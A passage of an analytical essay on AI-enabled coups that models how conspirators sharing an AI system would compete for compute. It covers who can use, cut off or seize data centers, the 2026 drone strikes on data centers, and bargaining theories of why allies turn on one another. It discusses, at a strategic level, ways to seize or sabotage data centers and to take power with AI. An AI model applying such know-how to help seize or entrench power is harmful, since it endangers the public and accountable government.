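The number of contests also matters. With nine times the compute and an m of 0.3, the executive wins a single struggle about 66 percent of the time. If power goes to whoever wins most of eleven independent struggles, the executive's chance rises to about 87 percent. But if the minister needs only one success in eleven, the minister's chance is about 99 percent. Even with an m of 1, when the minister wins each struggle only 10 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success is 69 percent. In a related point about disruption, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that an attacker who strikes at the right moment may not need overwhelming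 force.

The function also leaves out everything except compute. Taken literally, it gives a partner with no chips no chance, even if that partner commands artillery. One could count the minister's police or the commander's soldiers as a multiplier on their compute, but nobody knows how large that multiplier should be.

Nobody has measured m for AI in anything like a struggle for power, but board games offer a hint. In 2021, Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex with different amounts of compute and found that, over much of the range, a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. That corresponds to an m of about 1. But Jones's programs differed in how much compute they were trained with, whereas the partners have identical weights. Hex also has fixed rules and two players who can see the whole board.

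Even without a measurement of m, we can calculate how small it would have to be for the minister to have a real chance. To win one time in three against an executive who uses all million H100e, the minister would need an m of about 0.07. The executive would probably not use them all, since the chips also have to serve customers and run the government. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If the executive could spare only 1 percent of the chips, the minister would have the same chance with an m of about 0.14. An m that low is plausible for persuading twenty garrison commanders, but much less plausible for watching a country or searching for flaws in its computers.

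## Who can use, cut off or seize a data center

The last comparison assumed that the minister owned 64 H100e, the commander 10,000 and the executive a million, but ownership is seldom that simple. A company that runs an AI model often rents the chips from a second company, which may lease the building from a third and buy electricity from a fourth. Any of them can stop the work, and so can a government or an attacker with a few drones. How useful the executive's million chips are depends partly on how many other people can switch them off.

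### The four properties of compute in 2026

Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 for governing AI through compute because authorities can detect it, measure it and exclude people from it, and because a handful of companies control its supply. The same properties affect how much the partners can find out about one another's chips and what they can do about those chips.

Large sites are still easy to detect. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, data centers have averaged about 100,000 square feet, nearly two American football fields, and the ones for frontier AI can be much larger. Most are above ground, where they are hard to hide. Small installations are harder to detect. The minister's 64 H100e fit in eight servers and draw about 80 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a ministry's electricity bill. Loose chips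 are even harder to track. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite US export controls. Such a wide range suggests that governments lose track of many chips once they leave the factory.

Cloud companies can also still exclude people from compute, and routinely do so by deleting their accounts. But several parties can now cut off access to the same chips, and they may disagree.

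Outside analysts can measure computing power less exactly than the 2024 argument implied, because they rarely get to count chips and instead work from power use, spending and satellite pictures. But a partner who controls the grid, as the minister might, can read the executive's electricity meter. OpenAI's data centers averaged about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2025, so an extra 100 megawatts would mean roughly 90,000 more H100e, though the meter would not show what the chips were doing.

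The supply of AI chips is still concentrated, although buyers have a wider choice of designs than in 2024. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's. But TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading designs, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they use. At the end of 2025, ASML had no competitor for its most advanced chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of a rival machine but had not yet made working chips with it.

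### What the leading developers use and what they own

The best public data on who uses AI chips comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five leading developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Cloud companies |
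| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | SpaceXAI |

OpenAI's figure is one of the more certain because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, about 17-fold in two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use the same chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

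OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Google alone owned about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), more than OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI used combined and a quarter of all the AI compute that chip makers had sold. Some developers rent from direct competitors. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay what is now SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2.

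Some data centers run a developer's models even though the developer isn't the tenant. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud for its business customers. OpenAI gets a share of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips. Counting those chips would add about 25 percent, and possibly as much as 50 percent, to OpenAI's total.

If the executive ran a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, most of the executive's million H100e would belong to somebody outside the conspiracy. The executive could use them right after the takeover, but the owner might cut off access within hours.

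The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, probably less than 40 percent of the world's working supply. A partner who lost access to the main data center might therefore find chips elsewhere, but many would be in other countries. In an April 2025 study of about 500 AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had 75 percent of their total performance and China 15 percent. The data covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, and Chinese owners disclose less than American ones, so China's share is especially uncertain. If the remaining 10 percent applied to all working compute at the end of 2025, every other country combined would have had about 1.6 million H100e, so it is hard to imagine one conspirator controlling a million outside the United States and China.

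### The price of another one

Replacing a large site is expensive. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. At OpenAI's average power use, a million H100e need about a gigawatt. The partners' original data center, with 30,000 H100e, would cost much less to replace. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware in Colossus, which then had 200,000 chips, at about $7 billion, so 30,000 similar chips would cost roughly $1 billion. A government can find that much money but may not find a seller.

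Construction time varies more than cost. In 2024 the builders of Colossus had the first 100,000 chips running in 122 days, but they started with an empty factory and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. A site built on empty land commonly takes a year or more to deliver its first power, and longer if the local grid needs new lines or transformers. Installing the chips is quicker. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and by late that year this was down to weeks. So a partner with spare chips and an empty, powered building could recover from a loss within a few months, while a partner without the building would probably need years.

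### The parties and their powers

A single data center site can involve several companies. In Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the site, outside investors financed it, Oracle leases the buildings and runs the Nvidia chips inside, and OpenAI rents the computing power. The table shows what each kind of party can usually do under each of the three powers that make up custody.

| Party | Use | Exclude | Destroy | How fast | How reversible |
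|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant with logins | Yes, while the account lasts | Only its own staff and customers | Its own files and keys | Seconds | Logins easily, erased files only from backups |
| Chip owner | Yes | Any tenant | Yes | Minutes | Easily, if the owner only closes accounts |
| Site operator | Only with the owner's passwords | Everyone in the building | Yes, for example with water | Minutes | Usually within hours, unless hardware is damaged |
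| Power supplier | No | Everyone on that connection | Rarely | Seconds, or a day or more if the site has generators | Within hours or days |
| Chip maker | No | Future buyers, and owners who need parts or updates | Not normally | Months | By resuming deliveries |
| State | Only through people who can run the site | Anyone, by order or by force | Yes | Hours by force, weeks or longer by law | Orders yes, shelling no |

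Google holds the first three positions at many of its own sites, so it is much harder to dislodge than a developer that only rents. The entries describe typical cases, and contracts or local arrangements can change them.

#### Tenants and owners

In a well-documented case from September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's defense ministry was using. The Guardian and two partner outlets had reported in August that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Microsoft investigated, and on September 25 it announced that it had disabled the services. Israel has a powerful army, but the army could do nothing about servers in the Netherlands.

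But according to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the data out within days of the first report, about six weeks before the cutoff. Microsoft could stop the unit from using its computers, but it could not take back the recordings. The company also said that it had reviewed only its own business records, not the customer's content, so it had learned about the surveillance largely from journalists. An owner who respects a tenant's privacy may find out late, or never, that the tenant is plotting something. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military, which shows that an owner can choose precisely which services to cut.

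Owners can reverse a cutoff almost as quickly. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service about a week after the suspension.

#### Operators and power suppliers

The site operator manages the doors, cables and cooling. In November 2025 an accidental cooling failure at a data center near Chicago halted futures trading on CME, one of the world's largest exchanges, for about ten hours.

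Cutting grid power shuts down a data center only if the site has no good alternative supply. Batteries usually power a data center for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators commonly have enough fuel for a day or two before they need a delivery. The minister who controls the grid could therefore stop some sites at once, but whether others kept running would depend on who controlled the roads used for fuel deliveries.

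Many new sites will generate their own electricity. In March 2026 the largest American technology companies signed a White House pledge to build, bring or buy the power they need. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November the Army offered private developers land at nine bases for data centers and power plants. It won't consider proposals for a data center without a power plant. The grid operator could not cut off power to such a site, but staff would have to pass through a military checkpoint to reach it. The executive would therefore depend on the commander instead of the minister.

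#### The state

A government has power over every other party in the table, but that power is divided among different authorities. In April 2026 President Donald Trump made two formal findings under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry toward national defense. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) explains that one finding called the constrained electric grid an increasing threat to national defense, and the other found that financing risks and regulatory delays were holding up large energy projects. Less than three months later, New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. Federal regulators and regional grid operators govern wholesale electricity, while the states largely oversee retail prices and local distribution, so neither the federal government nor the state could simply overrule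 the other.

The April findings don't allow the government to take over an existing data center. They rest on section 303 of the act, which lets the government buy equipment, guarantee purchases and subsidize production. That could get transformers to a new site sooner. The original act included a power to requisition property, but this lapsed in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority.

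People who have overthrown the government may ignore the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling, but they would still need a data center's staff to obey them. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in Nijmegen, and a Dutch court suspended its chief executive. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's large plant in Dongguan. The Dutch government had legal authority over the company but very little control over the plant, and the Chinese unit told its workers to ignore instructions from the Netherlands. The head office stopped sending the unit silicon wafers, and car makers around the world ran short of simple chips. The Dutch minister suspended the order in November.

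### Location checks and remote off switches

A chip maker ordinarily loses control of a chip when it sells it. Nvidia can refuse to supply its next generation of chips, spare parts or software updates, which would hurt a partner within months or years, but it can't normally shut down the machines in the executive's data center remotely. Two kinds of technology might change this, and only one is close to ordinary use.

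A location check measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a server at a known location. Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the chip's answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal had to go there and back. The chip's user can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip also has to sign the answer with a secret key that never leaves the chip, or another machine closer to the server could answer for it.

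In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install, starting with its newest chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, called for location checks on all advanced chips under US export controls within six months of becoming law. Both responded to concern about chips being smuggled to China. Location checks work well for detecting that a chip has left the country, but they would help the partners much less, because a location accurate to a few hundred kilometers can't show whether the chip is in the executive's building or the commander's.

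An off switch is more contentious. In one design, the chip works only for a set time or a set number of calculations and then needs a new signed license. Whoever issues the licenses could stop the chip by withholding a new one, so the chip's user would depend on the issuer just as a user of encrypted weights depends on whoever holds the key. Sastry and colleagues included remote enforcement through hardware in their illustrative proposals, as well as a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. They said that some ideas of this kind still needed fundamental research, and they disagreed about which were desirable at all.

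In August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned it about possible backdoors, Nvidia said that its chips had no kill switches and should never have any, because hackers and hostile states would find a way to use them. This argument applies especially to conspirators, because if the executive installs a switch to control the minister's chips, the minister's spies will look for it first.

Other industries already have remote shutoff switches. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million worth of John Deere farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and shipped some of it to Chechnya. The dealer locked the machines remotely, so the combine harvesters would not start, though the thieves could still sell the parts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable ASML's most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. So a remote switch on AI chips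 is quite possible. For now, the owner's administrators are best placed to shut off a data center remotely, and they need only their ordinary passwords.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

Russia fired cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centers in 2022, according to Microsoft, but such attacks remained unusual until 2026. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), from the British charity Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), cites a conservative estimate that put the total at 27 by October 17. Most of the targets were general cloud sites, and few did much frontier AI work, but the buildings are similar enough to frontier AI data centers for the damage to be instructive.

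#### The Gulf, March

On March 1, early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, a data center in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was hit. AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire. According to Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted*, the local fire department cut power to the building and its generators. 404 Media's early report, *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, counted about 60 failed services, and the number later passed 109. AWS then confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company as expecting a prolonged recovery.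 Water from the fire suppression systems had added to the damage.

Cloud companies guard against fires and power cuts by dividing each region into availability zones, separate data centers that can replace one another as long as they don't all fail together. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time, so customers who had copied data from one zone to the other could lose both copies. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

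Six months later, much of this had become permanent. On September 15 AWS told customers that it could not recover data they had stored only in one of the Emirati zones, and Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, describes the whole Bahrain region as effectively offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage there had spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS's services were designed to withstand. AWS gave no date for recovery. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that the Emirates were considering putting data centers underground.

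Most customers were running again by then, because they had copies of their data and AWS had spare machines in other parts of the world. A partner who stored three copies of the weights elsewhere but had only one data center would still have the weights after losing it, but no machines to run them on.

#### Ukraine, September

In late September Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers and the networks of two large telecommunications companies. On September 23 about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv lost their fixed internet connections. Morales (2026), in *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*, reports that companies moved data abroad in response. Russia said that Ukrainian military intelligence had been using the site it bombed. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because a server used for a ministry's payroll looks the same as one used to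 plan drone raids.

#### Russia, October

Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, a company similar to Google that provides search, taxis, maps and cloud services in Russia. Drones hit its data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, overnight on October 7 and started a fire. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that traffic on Yandex's network fell to about 70 percent of normal while the company shifted work to its other sites, which drones then hit too. According to *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026), Sasovo and a site in Vladimir had shut down completely by October 11, and a third site, in the Kaluga region, had lost some of its equipment.

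The three sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. That is small next to OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, but they were half of Yandex's six data centers. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the strikes disrupted email, taxi bookings, food orders, payments and, in some homes, the voice assistant and its connected devices. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 business customers. The company told them not to rely on switching between its sites and arranged for three competitors to take some of them.

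Yandex's services recovered faster than its equipment. By October 29, three weeks after the first strike, Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). On November 10 it said that it had recovered about 97 percent of the affected cloud data and that the rest was permanently lost. Customers who had switched on automatic backups lost no data, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Industry sources cited in Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026) expected the equipment to take up to six months to replace.

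AI chips were the hardest part for Russia to replace. Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers with a total of some 3,800 Nvidia A100s, equal to about 1,200 H100e, and all three were in the data centers that Ukraine hit. For that reason, the Council on Foreign Relations article, published a few days after the strikes, predicted that they would set back Russian AI. But Yandex announced on October 26 that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Although Yandex had a strong incentive to say so, even if it was telling the truth, the supercomputers were still switched off more than two weeks after the last strike. Ukraine seems to have stopped Russia's largest technology company from using its best AI hardware without damaging any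 of it.

### Why breaking a site is easier than taking it

In all these cases the attackers wanted to shut the data centers down. None tried to capture one and use it, which is much harder and is what a partner who needs compute would want to do.

Suppose a captured site works only if it still has power, cooling, network links, undamaged servers, the administrators' passwords and enough staff who know the system. If each of the six has an independent 80 percent chance of surviving the takeover, all six survive 26 percent of the time. The site therefore fails 74 percent of the time, even if nobody tries to break it. These chances are invented, and in reality they would be linked, since a peaceful handover might preserve all six and a firefight might destroy them all. But an attacker who wants to break the site can target whichever of the six is easiest, and so should succeed far more than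 74 percent of the time.

The losing side can sabotage the site. An administrator who learns that soldiers are arriving needs only a minute or two to delete the accounts and erase the encryption keys. Soldiers could prevent this by arriving without warning, but the administrators may be working from home and able to do it remotely.

An attacker can also destroy a data center without being there. A drone operator can be hundreds of miles away and leave as soon as the drone hits. Whoever captures a data center has to stay in it and keep it supplied, while the power company, the previous owner and anyone with artillery can still disrupt it. Disabling a data center may also take little force. In September 2025, an accidental battery fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon shut down more than 600 systems and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup elsewhere.

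Armies have rarely captured very complex machinery intact, but Russian troops did so in March 2022, when they took the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine with its six reactors in working order and most of its Ukrainian staff still there. They held the site securely, but fighting kept cutting the power lines the plant needed, many of the workers left or refused to sign contracts with the new management, and by September 2022 the last reactor had stopped supplying the grid. This suggests that a group that seized a data center could still struggle to run it, though the comparison probably overstates the difficulty, because data centers are much less dangerous to restart than reactors.

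Unlike a foreign army, partners know the site, may have their own people inside, and can present a takeover as a routine change of management. If the executive is arrested quietly at home on a Sunday, the engineers may come to work on Monday and take instructions from whoever now occupies the executive's office. They are more likely to do so if the minister has already promised them their jobs. This kind of takeover depends much more on the loyalty of perhaps a few dozen people than on the number of soldiers outside.

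A partner could also remove the chips from the data center, as Yandex did with its own supercomputers. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators, equal to about 180 H100e, and weighs about 1.4 tonnes. The commander could double the 10,000 H100e at the army base by taking 55 racks, which weigh about 75 tonnes and would fit on a modest convoy of trucks. At the new site, the racks would need liquid cooling, nearly 7 megawatts of power and someone who could reconnect them.

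## Whether scarce compute makes partners turn on each other

A convoy like that would be hard to hide, and the executive would ask why the army needed another 10,000 H100e. The partners might not fight over compute, even though it is scarce and power seems to depend on it. People often share scarce things without violence, and political scientists who study the causes of war have worked out fairly precisely when sharing breaks down.

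### Why scarcity alone does not cause a fight

A war wastes some of whatever the two sides are fighting over. Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that both sides would therefore have done better to agree on the outcome without fighting. An explanation of a war has to include why they couldn't reach that agreement.

Suppose the executive and the minister each have an even chance of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of the chips. On average, each would get half of the remaining 80 percent, or 40 percent of the original total. Many divisions would give both of them more than that without a fight, and both would be better off accepting any of these than fighting.

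Making chips scarcer raises the value of both what each partner could win by fighting and what the fight would destroy, so it usually doesn't change whether fighting is worthwhile. It can do so when fighting also risks harms that don't grow with the value of the chips, such as being killed. If chips become valuable enough, those harms matter relatively little, and fewer ways of dividing the chips would leave both partners better off than fighting.

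Fearon finds two main reasons why rational rivals fight anyway. Each may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and have a reason to lie about them. Or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. He also considers prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but finds that explanation less convincing. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that fighting over such prizes is also a commitment problem. Two claimants to a throne could draw lots instead of fighting, with odds that match their chances in a war, but the loser may not accept the result.

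Hidden strength is a danger for the partners because nobody has measured how much an advantage in compute helps in a struggle for power. If the executive expects to win 90 percent of the time and the minister thinks the odds are even, the executive will want at least 72 percent of the chips and the minister at least 40 percent. No split can satisfy both, since these demands add up to 112 percent. The executive could explain the plan for winning to persuade the minister, but that would help the minister defeat it.

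### The advantage of striking first

Even partners who agree about their relative strength may fight if attacking first gives an advantage. Powell and Fearon model this for states, and a version of Powell's model also fits two partners.

The partners divide a prize worth 1. In an ordinary fight, the executive would win with probability p. Attacking first adds δ to the attacker's chance, and fighting destroys a share d of the prize. If the executive's share is x, the executive prefers keeping it to attacking when

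x ≥ (p + δ)(1 − d)

The minister has the rest, and prefers keeping it to attacking when

1 − x ≥ (1 − p + δ)(1 − d)

Adding the two lines shows that a division acceptable to both exists only if

(1 + 2δ)(1 − d) ≤ 1

If d is 0.2, δ can be at most 0.125, so evenly matched partners could stay peaceful even if the attacker would win 62.5 percent of the time. If the attacker would win 70 percent of the time, each partner would need 56 percent of the prize to stay peaceful, which is impossible.

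| Share of the prize that fighting destroys | Largest δ that still allows a deal |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.056 |
| 20% | 0.125 |
| 30% | 0.214 |
| 50% | Any |

The condition doesn't contain p, so whether it holds doesn't depend on how unequal the partners are. Suppose δ is 0.05 and d is 0.2. Evenly matched partners need 44 percent each, which leaves 12 percent to bargain over. If the executive would win an ordinary fight 90 percent of the time, the executive needs 76 percent and the minister needs 12 percent, which still leaves 12 percent to bargain over. Unequal compute changes the terms of the deal but does not by itself make either partner attack.

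Scarce compute does cause trouble if the partners' shares don't match their strength. An equal split would give the stronger executive 50 percent, far short of 76 percent. Partners who believed that having the same model weights made them equal might agree to that split on the first day, but the one with the most chips would soon want to change it.

Like Schelling, Fearon illustrates the first-strike problem with two gunslingers. He adds that even if both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back unless there is a sheriff. People who expect to meet again can often cooperate by punishing anyone who cheats, but a dead gunslinger can't do that, and a partner in prison probably can't either. Powell adds that a partner who keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike first, so waiting alone shifts power to the other.

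Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to rule out every deal. European leaders in July 1914 apparently placed an extreme value on striking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such an advantage mostly narrows the range of possible deals, which makes other disputes more dangerous.

The advantage of striking first could be larger for partners in one capital. The executive can delete everyone else's logins in minutes, and the minister can have the executive arrested without warning. How much of the prize is destroyed depends on the method. Shelling a data center could ruin it for months, as the drone strikes in the Gulf did, and if a fight destroys half of the prize, a deal is always possible. But a quiet arrest might destroy only 2 percent if the engineers keep coming to work. An advantage of just over one percentage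 point would then be enough to rule out any division of the prize that both partners would accept. The partners' peace is therefore more at risk when one of them can seize the data center and keep it running than when a fight would wreck it.

### A partner whose compute is growing

A deal can also fail because one partner is getting stronger, even if striking first brings no advantage. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, which a state fights to keep a rival from overtaking it.

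Suppose the prize pays out 1 every year, and the partners value each year's payout at β times that of the year before. The executive would win a fight with probability p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. If the minister attacks now, the minister can expect

(1 − p₁)(1 − d) ÷ (1 − β)

If the minister waits, the most the executive can offer this year is the whole payout. From next year the executive is stronger, and will leave the minister only what the minister could get by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most

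1 + β(1 − p₂)(1 − d) ÷ (1 − β)

The minister attacks now if attacking is worth more, which simplifies to

(1 − d)[(1 − p₁) − β(1 − p₂)] > 1 − β

Suppose new data centers will raise the executive's chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent, fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, and β is 0.9. The left side is then 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.09), or 0.328, which is greater than the right side, 0.1, so the minister attacks. Attacking is worth a total of 4 to the minister, while waiting is worth at most 1.72.

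The fight is wasteful, because peace would be worth 10 to the two of them together and fighting leaves only 8. But to prevent it, the executive would have to promise the minister a generous share in later years, and by then would have no reason to keep that promise. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack. The minister might expect to live comfortably, with a title and a pension, and still prefer to fight while the odds are even.

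How much the executive's chance of winning must grow before the minister attacks depends on who will set the terms afterward. In Fearon's model the executive will set them, and a rise from 50 to just over 58 percent is enough to make the minister attack. In Powell's model the declining side, here the minister, makes the offers and so keeps whatever the partners save by not fighting. The executive's chance would then have to rise above 83 percent.

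If the partners' odds of winning equal the ratio of their compute (the case where m is 1 in the contest success function), the executive reaches these two points with 1.4 and 5 times the minister's compute. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. If the two partners started with equal compute, and the executive's grew at that pace while the minister's did not change, the executive would pass the lower point in three months and the higher one in 14.

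The speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose the executive's chance of winning a fight rises from 50 to 90 percent in four equal yearly steps, and the minister makes the offers. The executive is willing to give up the entire payout for those four years to grow stronger in peace. Waiting is then worth about 5.3 to the minister, more than the 4 from attacking. If the executive makes the offers instead, waiting is worth at most 3.88, slightly less than attacking, so the minister still attacks.

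In these models, the partner whose power is growing does better by waiting than by attacking. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that some weak but rising states have gone to war anyway, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. The minister is more likely to attack, but the executive might too.

### When a ruler no longer needs allies

Dictators' allies turned on them long before AI. Svolik (2012) distinguishes a dictator's conflict with the population from the conflict with the elites who share power. The elites have been the greater danger. By Svolik's count, insiders removed 205 of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

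Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models how a dictator's allies can lose their protection against him. He uses his position to take power from them, and they try to deter him by threatening a coup. As long as they can carry out the threat, the dictatorship is "contested". But they can't see everything he does, and a coup may fail, so they may tolerate some of his attempts to take power. If he accumulates enough power this way, they can no longer remove him, and the dictatorship is "established".

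AI could make that change much faster. Even dictators currently depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. Forethought warns that a leader could replace them all with AI, including close allies. The minister would then face a very large shift in power. If the executive's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 99 percent in one step, waiting is worth at most 2.9 to the minister, even on Powell's more generous terms, while attacking is worth 4.

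Replacing staff with AI systems also gives the executive less to lose in a fight with the allies. Arresting the minister may cause chaos while the ministry's staff run the police, but once AI systems do their work, a staff walkout does the executive little harm. The allies are therefore strongest in the early months, when the executive still needs them, and if they expect to be replaced, they have a reason to act then.

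This is still a forecast, since AI systems can't yet do many of these jobs to a professional standard. Replacing hundreds of thousands of officials would also take a great deal of compute, so the minister could watch the executive's chips for early signs that this was happening.

### Why the partners might keep the peace

Some properties that make compute worth fighting over also make it easier to share. The partners can divide chips in almost any proportion and move them between sites. Fearon observes that a rising state may have reason to give away some sources of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which powers that gained territory let others gain some too, as an example of this.

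The executive could do the same with chips by sending half of every new shipment to a site that the minister controls. This works because compute is a rival good, meaning that whatever one partner uses is unavailable to the other. An extra copy of the weights would not change the balance.

Each time a partner gives up chips, it becomes weaker and may face further demands. Fearon showed in a later paper that such a series of concessions doesn't lead to war if small concessions shift power only slightly. Powell calculates that when fighting destroys a share d, war becomes certain only if the chance of winning suddenly jumps by at least d ÷ (1 − d), which is 25 percentage points if d is 0.2.

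One more rack rarely makes much difference to a partner who already has hundreds. It could matter to a partner who has almost none, because a few more chips may provide enough memory to run the model. With three partners, the balance of power can also shift suddenly without any chips being moved, if one partner changes sides. For example, the commander may abandon the minister for the executive.

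The partners could also meter their compute. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *Institutions and Power-sharing in Dictatorships*, argue that parties and legislatures can help dictatorships last by reducing the problems that secrecy causes between a ruler and his allies. A weekly meeting at which all three partners saw the electricity readings and the list of running jobs might reduce the same problems among them. But Boix and Svolik also argue that such institutions work only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Learning that the executive has doubled the number of chips does little good for a minister who can't respond.

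Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that regimes founded by rebels are usually very durable. In a long war, rebel leaders have to hand real control to their commanders, and this shared history makes later deals between them credible. Partners in an AI-enabled coup may have no such history. If the AI does most of the work and the takeover lasts a week, the executive may never have had to trust the commander with anything important.

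Keeping the peace costs money too. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". Suppose two evenly matched partners each hold half the prize, fighting would destroy a fifth of it, and striking first gives neither an advantage. If each must spend more than a tenth of the prize every year on guards, informers and spare generators, and the winner would no longer need them, each can expect to do better by attacking than by keeping the peace.

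### Deterrence by sabotage

Partners who can't trust one another's promises might instead rely on being able to sabotage one another's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will deter one another this way, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage its project before it got that far. Sabotage would be possible because frontier projects need huge data centers, which are hard to hide or defend. If every state expects sabotage, none will dare to bid openly for dominance.

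Hendrycks and colleagues describe attacks that escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and, finally, wider hostilities. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to build data centers away from cities, allow inspections and make clear which projects they would attack. They also discuss off switches that rivals would control jointly.

MAIM could in principle solve the problem of the growing partner. The minister attacks early because an attack will be less likely to succeed later. If the minister can be sure that the executive's data center will be just as easy to disable next year, the minister has no reason to attack early.

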